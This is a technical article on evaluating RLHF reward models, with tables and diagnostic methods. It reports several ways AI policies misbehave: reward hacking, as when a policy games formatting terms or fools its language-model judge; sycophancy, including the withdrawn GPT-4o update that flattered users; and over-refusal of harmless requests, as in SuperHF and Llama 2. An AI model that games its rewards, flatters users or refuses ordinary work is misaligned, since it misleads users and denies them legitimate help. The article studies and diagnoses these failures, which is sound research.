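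Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *RewardBench 2*. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks.

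The relationship with PPO was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on their test tasks, against 17 reward models. (The last two columns average different tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.)

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
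| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Within the first group, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the policy, and the second-lowest scorer produced the best PPO result. Three of the reward models were made deliberately poor by training them on flipped preference labels. Across the other 14, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among top reward models.

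Other experiments found positive correlations, and the choice of reward models explains much of the disagreement. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. Random flips mainly make a reward model noisier, but real reward models also differ in their systematic errors. When Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 existing reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

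A benchmark score is a reasonable way to reject a poor reward model or to choose one for best-of-n sampling, but a bad way to choose among good ones for reinforcement learning.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based ones had the highest benchmark scores and the strongest best-of-16 results, yet PPO against them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same pretrained model, so a shared base was not enough to produce larger gains.

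A mild bias may be part of the cause. Malik and colleagues scored responses from eight language models and found that reward models ranked outputs from their own base model or its relatives higher than other reward models did. In best-of-16, every candidate comes from the policy, so this bias has little effect on which one is chosen. But PPO can shift the policy towards the favoured style, which may not improve its answers.

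A mismatch in reward scale could also contribute. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05, and the gap persisted when they repeated the mismatched runs at 0.0325. But that change is too small to compensate if one reward model's scores spread several times as widely as another's. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own SFT model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

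It also matters how closely the reward model's training prompts match the prompts used in PPO. The two Tulu-based reward models in the third row had trained on a different set of prompts from the one PPO used, and their policies ended 1 to 4 points behind those in the first row. Ivison and colleagues found a similar effect in mathematics, where their 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model produced worse GSM8K results when PPO used prompts from outside UltraFeedback. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO training on GSM8K's own prompts raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. The larger reward model apparently generalized better to questions unlike those in its training data.

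### Correct rankings that train slowly

Even perfect accuracy on the policy's own responses does not guarantee fast training. Suppose a policy writes either a good response, with probability p, or a bad one. The gradient of its average reward with respect to the good response's logit is p(1 − p) times the difference in score. When p = 0.5, a difference of 1 gives a gradient of 0.25 and a difference of 0.01 gives only 0.0025, although the reward model ranks the responses correctly in both cases.

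*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this using reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's responses to one prompt. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the paper proves that the gradient then can't grow quickly during training. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. A policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, and can learn faster from an almost completely inaccurate one if it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else.

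In the two-response example, multiplying the rewards by 100 would solve the problem. Standardising a reward model's scores across all prompts may not, because the scores can vary widely between prompts but barely differ between the policy's responses to the same prompt. GRPO normalises rewards within each group of responses to a prompt, which should remove much of the problem but also amplifies noise.

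To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the gold standard and trained five proxy reward models. The training pairs came from the initial policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, for some prompts and from UltraFeedback for the rest. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The table gives each model's variance on a common scale and its accuracy on responses from the policy and from UltraFeedback.

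| Training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy outperformed even direct training on the gold scores. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner with proxies and could then decline. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL. So accuracy still affects how good the policy can become, even where variance determines how soon it improves.

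After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, and measuring after a single epoch favours models that improve it quickly. High variance is also not enough by itself. In a separate test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in gold reward, because it was inaccurate.

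Shang and colleagues describe a case in which a wrong score helps training. In their simplified setting, a response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The logit of a mediocre response with a probability of 30% and an advantage of 0.5 grows at 0.15, while that of an excellent response with a probability of 1% and an advantage of 1.5 grows at only 0.015. The policy therefore settles on the mediocre response first and may stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a very low score avoids this delay, even though it is less accurate.

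They also propose a corrected measure that doesn't count a misranked pair as an error if both responses score below the policy's average for that prompt, because training generally moves the policy away from both. This measure usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

### Is moderate accuracy better?

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) claims that moderately accurate reward models train better language models than highly accurate ones. Chen and colleagues trained three T5 models, the largest with under a billion parameters, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, they used reward models trained for different numbers of steps, from 2 to 5,730. The best language models came from reward models in the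 middle of the range.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. Three other reward models judged the policies, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% on the three tasks. The most accurate reward models used in training reached 69%, 77% and 70% on the same tasks. The judges were hardly more accurate than these models, and their errors could make moderately accurate reward models appear to produce the best policies.

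Varying the reward model's training time also changes the scale of its rewards, and therefore the effective β. Chen and colleagues stopped runs that exceeded a KL limit, so a reward model with larger reward gaps between responses could have reached that limit sooner. They attribute the pattern to overfitting, but their experiment does not separate the effects of overfitting and scale.

Reward variance may partly explain why the most accurate reward models didn't train the best policies. For relevance and completeness, the reward models that trained the best T5-small policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones, but for factuality they gave less variable rewards. These results are a reason to try more than one checkpoint of a reward model, but they don't justify choosing a less accurate one on purpose. Chen and colleagues call for tests on larger models and other datasets.

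### Testing a reward model before and during training

The most direct improvement on a standard test set is to measure accuracy on pairs of responses sampled from the current policy, using the prompts planned for training. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five proxies on UltraFeedback's responses and the least accurate on the policy's. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is 1.5 points, small enough to detect a gap like the one in that experiment.

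Wen and colleagues found less benefit from sampling test responses from the policy. It raised the rank correlation with PPO results only from 0.61 to 0.65, within the noise, and lowered the correlation with best-of-n results. However, their reward models were trained on responses from the same language models and differed in how many labels were wrong, so the test had no mismatch in the source of responses to detect. Testing on the policy's responses should be more useful when a team downloads a reward model or reuses an old one, because its training responses may have come from a different language model.

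Measuring accuracy by score range can reveal errors among the high-scoring responses that optimisation favours. The team can sample 64 responses to each of 50 prompts, pair the highest-scoring response with one from the middle, and ask labelers which is better without showing them the scores. In the 1% example, labelers would reject the top response for about 24 of the 50 prompts. In 50 random pairs, the reward model would misrank about one. Wen and colleagues offer some support for this design. When they ranked responses by gold score, PPO results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of one high-ranking and one middling response. For best-of-n, the correlation was stronger for pairs of one middling and one low-ranking response.

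The team can use the same samples to test the reward model before any reinforcement learning. For n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, it picks the highest-scoring of n responses and asks an independent evaluator, such as a fresh labeler or a program that checks answers, to grade it. If grades fall as n grows, the reward model is already misleading at a KL of about 3 nats. The evaluator's independence matters because, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, training and evaluation failures are correlated when both rely on human approval.

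A reward model can pass this trial and still fail under PPO, as the Llama-based ones did, because PPO can move the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-64 does. Of these tests, only a short PPO run with the same evaluator would have revealed the problem.

During training, the policy's responses move away from those in the original comparisons, so the team should repeat the accuracy test on new samples from the policy. Accuracy can fall even when the reward model is not at fault, because the policy's responses grow more alike as it becomes more consistent, and labelers then agree less about which is better. To check for this, the team should have two labelers judge some of the pairs and compare the reward model's accuracy with how often the labelers agree.

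If accuracy has fallen further than agreement, the remedy is to retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's responses. The Pythia experiment suggests keeping some of the old data, although it sampled only from the initial policy. Drawing half the training pairs from the policy raised accuracy on its responses from 58.7% to 64.0% and left accuracy on UltraFeedback almost unchanged. Replacing the other half as well raised accuracy on the policy's responses by only 2 more points and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by nearly 13 points.

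## What do policies exploit in a reward model, and how is it found?

New comparisons correct a reward model only if labelers penalize whatever the policy has learned to exploit. Often they don't, because most known exploits exaggerate something labelers had reason to like. A longer answer may contain more information, agreeing with the user is right when the user is right, and some requests should be refused. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to reward length, agreement or refusal in itself, and a policy can then score well by producing them where they aren't justified.

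### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions. Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. RLCD consists of dialogue responses that a language model generated when instructed to be helpful or unhelpful. With all three datasets, responses grew longer as the reward rose.

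The researchers separated the effect of length from other improvements by grouping responses into 20-token length ranges and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each range. In a hypothetical example, short responses score 0 and long ones score 1 before training, and training adds 0.1 to both. If the share of long responses also rises from 20% to 90%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 1.0. Of that 0.8 gain, 0.1, or 12.5%, is improvement at equal length.

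| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 2.0% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because few buckets contained responses from both before and after training. With β at 0.12 instead of 0.04, PPO produced shorter responses and the share rose to 15.1%, so length still explained most of the gain. On Stack, responses were already close to the length limit before training, so PPO had less room to lengthen them.

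The labels favour longer responses only mildly, but the correlations in the last row, measured among eight responses to the same prompt, are high. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward gap on each training pair over several epochs. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs. In most of the pairs with large gaps, the longer response scored higher, including many where labelers had chosen the shorter one. The reward models had learned mostly from a small set of easy, length-biased examples.

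The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policies to the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. PPO with the learned reward models reached 58%, 58% and 63%.

The simulated annotators may favour length too, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave longer text than the length-only policy but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Without a KL penalty, the length-only policy's win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. The researchers hypothesize that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. The length-only run is a useful baseline because if a policy trained on a learned reward can't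 beat it, beating the SFT model isn't evidence that the reward model has captured quality.

### Flattery

A sycophantic policy agrees with users when it should correct them. Sycophancy is harder to see in a training log than response length, because no routinely logged metric measures it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 human preference comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a logistic regression predicted the human choice from those labels. The regression was 71.3% accurate on new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Both it and truthfulness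 made a response more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 points.

The regression averages over users who are right and users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases, using a language model to rate how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which labelers chose the response that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries.

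| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that people generally reward flattery. In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters favoured agreement most where users had made invalid moral claims.

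A weak preference in the data can have a large effect on a policy. In HH-RLHF, labelers chose the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. A reward model that learned this preference as a fixed bonus would add ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35 points, to the more agreeable response's score. At a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy would then multiply the odds of that response by about 35 if nothing else differs. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives a factor of 2.7. The bonus would also reward agreeing with users who are wrong, even if labelers mainly preferred agreement with users who were right.

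To test for such a bonus in a real reward model, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored a persuasive flattering response above a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that preference may be due to the flattering response's greater detail, since the bare correction explained nothing. The reward model usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the flattering response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering response higher 45% of the time.

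Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to praise text because the user liked it and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-n sampling from another model, with n up to 32, reduced the repetition of such mistakes and the tendency to change answers to fit the user's guess. Some flattery was present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining or SFT must have contributed.

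Models can also learn flattery from the instructions given to an automated judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train 3-billion-parameter Llama models against judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, these models agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played down the same values. The effect is small, given that the researchers picked these values because they seemed likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions.

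### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. In Lambert's example, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the rewards and the tests.

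The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. With equal weights, the honest answer leads by 0.5. If the thumbs reward has three times the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.5. Tripling the scale of the thumbs reward would have the same effect, even with equal weights.

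Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and the company had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model based on the positive measurements, despite the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

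The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error. OpenAI says such tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a policy trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said behaviour or personality problems could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and gave hands-on testing more weight.

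OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it includes no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward. That reward is a plausible cause, but the published evidence doesn't separate its effect from those of the changes to memory and data.

### Refusals and collapsed outputs

SuperHF, Mukobi and colleagues' alternative to PPO, samples 16 responses to a prompt and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one. In a run with no KL penalty, someone asked the model how an ice-cream machine dispenses ice cream. The response began "This conversation cannot continue" and went on repetitively about community standards and content moderators. The model gave nearly the same response to almost every adversarial prompt and to some harmless ones.

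The training prompts help explain why the model refuses so often. Two of the five sources, which supplied 40% of the prompts, contained many inappropriate requests, and a refusal is often the best answer to those. Once a model refuses nearly everything, all 16 samples for a harmless question may be refusals. Choosing the best of them can't teach the model to answer, however low the reward model scores them.

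Mukobi and colleagues found the problem by using METEOR, a measure of text overlap, to compare pairs of responses to different prompts. Overlap rose sharply in the run without a KL penalty. The reward curve did not show this, since that run reached the highest rewards. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, overlap stayed close to that of the original LLaMA model, at a slightly lower reward.

Some excessive refusals have causes other than the reward model. Lambert recounts that Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, on the grounds that harming a process was unethical. He cautions against blaming the training method alone, because system prompts and the developers' choice of data also affect refusals. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a team can give the SFT model and the final policy the same harmless questions containing alarming words, with the same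 system prompt and no external safety filter. If the SFT model already refuses them, the cause predates reinforcement learning.

### Formatting and stock phrases

A policy can exploit formatting even when a program computes the reward. As Ackermann and colleagues describe, rule-based rewards for mathematics often include one term for a correct answer and another for putting the answer inside a particular tag. Learning to use the tag is much easier than learning to solve problems. If each term is worth 1 point, a policy that goes from using the tag 20% of the time to always using it gains 0.8 points on average without solving any more problems. Logging the two terms separately immediately shows that the gain came from formatting.

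Formatting can also mislead a language model judge that supplies the reward about whether an answer is correct. A rise in the size of the training gradient may be a warning sign. In a run that Ackermann and colleagues plotted, the gradient grew just as the policy began to fool its judge and the true reward collapsed. A bug or a bad batch can also enlarge the gradient, so a spike is a reason to read the samples but doesn't prove that the policy is fooling the judge.

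Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. The company traced the habit to the training of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which used a reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

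That comparison between settings pointed to the source, but removing the setting did not end the problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions fell when the company retired the personality in March, then rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had it. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing the words. A habit learned from a reward can reach a later model through SFT data, and a team that checks only the later model's reward would not find the cause. OpenAI removed the reward signal and also filtered the training data.

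### How to look for an exploit

The team first reads the highest-scoring responses to 50 or so unrelated prompts side by side, because this needs no theory of what has gone wrong. A stock phrase that looks natural in one response stands out when it appears in ten. Counting phrases helps find those too rare to notice by reading. For example, a phrase that occurs in 50 of 1,000 policy responses would appear only two or three times in 50 responses on average. If it occurs in only 5 of 1,000 SFT responses, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

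Once the team suspects a feature, the most direct test is to change only that feature and score the response again. For example, the RLHF model's summary of the beach post ended with the poster's "Thanks!". If deleting the word lowers the score by 0.3 points, then at β = 0.1, training to the optimum raises the odds of keeping it about 20-fold. One response proves little, but if the edited version scores lower on far more than half of 200 prompts, the reward model rewards the feature in general.

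A language model can rewrite a response to change features that can't simply be deleted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, includes prompts for adding and removing jargon and vagueness. One is for an overview that sounds comprehensive but gives little detail. Its counterpart is for a more precise response of roughly the same length, so that length doesn't distort the comparison. Comparing two rewrites is also safer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because the rewriting model may add its own style to anything it rewrites.

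An edited pair shows that a reward model responds to a feature, but not whether it should. To check that, labelers should judge the same pairs. If the reward model scores the vaguer version higher in 70% of pairs and labelers choose it in only 30%, the reward model is overrating vagueness. If both figures are 70%, more labels from the same people won't help, and the team has to decide whether it wants what its labelers chose.

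Regression can test many features at once without rewriting any responses. The team scores several SFT responses to each prompt and regresses the reward on length, number of headings, use of bold type and so on. It should first subtract each prompt's average from every variable, since the reward's zero point can differ between prompts. If each extra token adds 0.005 points among the SFT responses and the finished policy writes 130 more tokens, length alone predicts a gain of 0.65 points. An actual gain of 0.82 would leave only 0.17 points for other improvements.

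An edit can show whether the reward model credits length or the information that tends to come with it, but a regression can't. It is also hard to separate the effects of features that occur together, such as length and headings, with a regression. Sharma and colleagues had this problem with beliefs that users stated and beliefs that they only implied, and reported one combined effect because the separate estimates might have been unreliable.

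A second reward model, like the one that Bai and colleagues trained on the other half of their data, can reveal exploits that no one has thought of. But two halves of one dataset share their labelers' biases, and when Mukobi and colleagues trained two reward models on separate prompts, the models tended to give the same responses similar scores. A second model trained on data from another source would be a stricter check. For instance, a model trained on Community Alignment should reward agreement with invalid moral claims less than one trained on Chatbot Arena.

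Finally, the team can search for bad responses that score well. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions, sampled 4,096 responses to each and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. Some samples corrected the user despite the instruction. For the hardest misconceptions, the top-scoring response was flattering about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward model that always ranked truthful responses first.

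The same search works for any flaw a team can describe in a prompt, such as confident answers with no substance. The test is demanding because choosing the best of 4,096 responses uses 7.3 nats of KL, measured from a model that already has the flaw. A failure shows that the reward model overrates some bad responses. Whether training will reinforce those responses also depends on how often the policy writes them.

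### What corrected reward models achieve

Singhal and colleagues tried to reduce length bias by lowering the reward for long responses during PPO, but training then failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, training succeeded and responses became shorter, but annotators preferred them to those of ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. The researchers had more success correcting the reward model.

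They tried two changes to the reward model's training data. Length balancing removes comparisons until the longer response wins as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. Random pairing adds comparisons in which a prompt's rejected response beats a good response to a different prompt, which teaches the reward model to check relevance. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its scores and response length.

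| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Length balancing | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the length bias on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model was barely better than guessing. On RLCD, balancing removed almost none of the bias, even though the data no longer favoured longer or shorter responses. Random pairing halved the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and cut it by about a third on the other two datasets, without reducing accuracy.

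Results for the trained policies were just as uneven. With balancing on Stack, the policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and annotators preferred its responses to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. This is the project's best evidence that a reward model can learn something more useful than length. With balancing on RLCD, the policy's responses were preferred only 44% of the time. With random pairing, the figures were 58% on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

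Correcting for flattery can take much less work. Sharma and colleagues prefixed each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, then scored responses with the same Claude 2 reward model. Best-of-n sampling consistently produced less flattery with these scores than with the ordinary ones. The reward model could therefore identify truthful answers better than its usual scores suggested. The exchange didn't fully solve the problem, since an ideal reward model still did much better on the misconceptions.

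Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose correcting the data by checking how often labelers rewarded agreement with valid and invalid claims, then reweighting the comparisons before training. A team can also correct the data by adding edited pairs. For example, if labelers see no difference in quality between a plain response and a version full of jargon, the team can add the pair as a tie.

These corrections all require someone to identify the feature first. Once length no longer raises the reward, the policy may start using headings or flattery instead, so the team should repeat the whole search after each correction, including the reading. When OpenAI looked beyond goblins and gremlins, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

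## What happens when supervised fine-tuning is skipped?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy already produces occasionally, so the starting model matters as much as the reward. Teams that skip SFT and start from a base model usually cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to solve competition mathematics without any SFT. But a program checked R1-Zero's answers, and its base model had been trained on a lot of worked mathematics. RLHF by definition relies on human feedback instead of such a program, and base models vary in how much relevant material they were trained on.

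### What SFT supplies

A base model given the Reddit post about the beach date may continue it with a comment, a second post or more of the story. SFT on example summaries makes a short summary the likely continuation.

SFT also teaches the model where to stop. During pretraining, the end-of-text marker appears only at the end of a document. More text usually follows an answer on a web page, so a base model rarely produces the marker after answering. Every SFT example ends with the marker. Without SFT, many responses run on to the length limit, and the reward model scores the answer together with whatever comes after it.

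Ziegler and colleagues trained their summarisation policy directly from pretrained GPT-2, so they had to set the stopping point with a rule. They showed labelers only summaries with a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and cut the text at that break. During training, any summary without such a break received a fixed reward of −1. This penalty was mild because they had scaled the reward model to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the pretrained model's samples. A summary that the reward model would have scored at −1.5 received a higher reward if it had no line break in that range.

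The third thing SFT supplies is a fair chance that good responses turn up in the samples at all.

### The chance of sampling a good response

If a policy writes a good response to a prompt with probability p, the probability that none of n samples is good is (1 − p)ⁿ. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per update when it trained R1-Zero, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The table applies the formula using those numbers.

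| Probability of a good response | All 16 samples miss it | Prompts out of 32 with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 85% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 26 |

If each sample has a 0.001 probability of being a good response, only one prompt in every two updates, on average, gives the policy a good response to learn from. It would take 693 samples per prompt to have a 50% chance of getting at least one.

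A capable model can look weak because it formats its answers badly. If a base model solves 40% of the problems but puts its answer where the checking program can find it only 2% of the time, its measured success rate is 0.8%. At that rate, there is an 88% chance that none of sixteen samples will be marked correct.

A low initial success rate doesn't always prevent learning. When all prompts call for the same format, one success makes that format more likely on every prompt, so the success rate can climb quickly after a slow start. A rare fact, or a rare method for one kind of problem, benefits much less from success on other prompts.

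Whether a team notices that every sample is bad depends on the type of reward. If a program scores the responses, all 16 get zero, and the team can see from the flat reward curve that something is wrong. A reward model gives the responses slightly different scores. GRPO amplifies those differences, so the policy moves towards the least bad response, or towards the longest if the reward model favours length. The reward then rises, and training appears to be working even though the policy has never sampled a good response.

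### The KL cost of learning a format

Training the policy to use a format that the reference policy rarely produces also takes up part of the KL budget. If the reference policy uses the format with probability p, the way to make it certain with the smallest KL is to drop every response without the format and keep the relative proportions of the rest. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as probable, so every log ratio, and therefore the KL, is ln(1/p). This is 6.9 nats for p = 0.001, 2.3 for p = 0.1, and 0.05 if SFT has already raised the format's probability to 0.95. Going from 0.001 to only 90% still takes 5.9 nats.

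Learning the format would therefore use almost all of a 6-nat budget, the limit Ziegler and colleagues set for their story-writing model. Raising the budget to make room for the format would not constrain the policy as well, because the policy could use the extra nats to exploit the reward model instead.

The size of the penalty also depends on β. In the standard objective, a KL divergence of 6.9 nats reduces the reward by 0.69 points at β = 0.1 but by only 0.007 at β = 0.001. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. GRPO weighs its penalty somewhat differently, so the second figure is only a rough guide. R1-Zero could therefore learn a new format with almost no penalty. A team that skips SFT but keeps a β meant for an SFT reference gives its policy a much harder task.

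KL values measured from different references are not comparable. For any policy π,

KL(π‖π_base) = KL(π‖π_SFT) + E_π[ln(π_SFT/π_base)].

If the only effect of SFT was that a format the base model used one time in a thousand is now always used, the last term is 6.9 nats, so a policy 3 nats from the SFT model is 9.9 nats from the base model. Someone comparing the logs of two runs, one started from each model, might conclude that the run from the base model has drifted dangerously far, even if both runs produced the same policy. To compare the runs, the team should measure both KLs from the same model, using fresh samples from each finished policy.

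### When the reward model has never seen base-model text

Teams usually train the reward model on comparisons between an SFT model's responses. A base model's responses differ in ways those comparisons didn't cover. For example, a base model might answer the question well, then invent the user's next question and answer that too. The reward model has to extrapolate to score the whole text, and the score could be high if it has learned to favor longer responses.

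The KL penalty normally limits such extrapolation, but when the reference is a base model, the penalty pulls the policy back towards text unlike the reward model's training data. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this mismatch in summarisation by first labelling samples from the pretrained model, then adding labels on the policy's samples as the policy changed.

A team can test for the problem before training by sampling 200 responses from the base model, cutting each one where the answer ends, and scoring both versions with the reward model. If the reward model often scores the uncut version higher, the run will probably teach the policy to ramble.

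### What early RLHF projects did

Early projects used SFT in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on books before training it to continue stories, which matched the model to the kind of text but gave it no examples of the desired style. For summarisation, they tried reinforcement learning both from the pretrained model and after SFT on human-written summaries. The ROUGE scores in the table measure word overlap with human-written summaries.

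| | Reddit, no SFT | Reddit, SFT first | News, no SFT | News, SFT first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole | 71% | 6% | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries out of 30 | 26 | 11 | 29 | 20 |
| Average ROUGE | 11.2 | 12.5 | 28.7 | 31.6 |
| Share of labeler comparisons won | 80% | 20% | 74% | 26% |

Labelers preferred the policy trained without SFT, and it was more accurate than the policy trained after SFT. But its ROUGE score was lower, even below that of the model with SFT alone. The policy learned to copy when it started from the pretrained model, whereas after SFT it kept paraphrasing, often wrongly.

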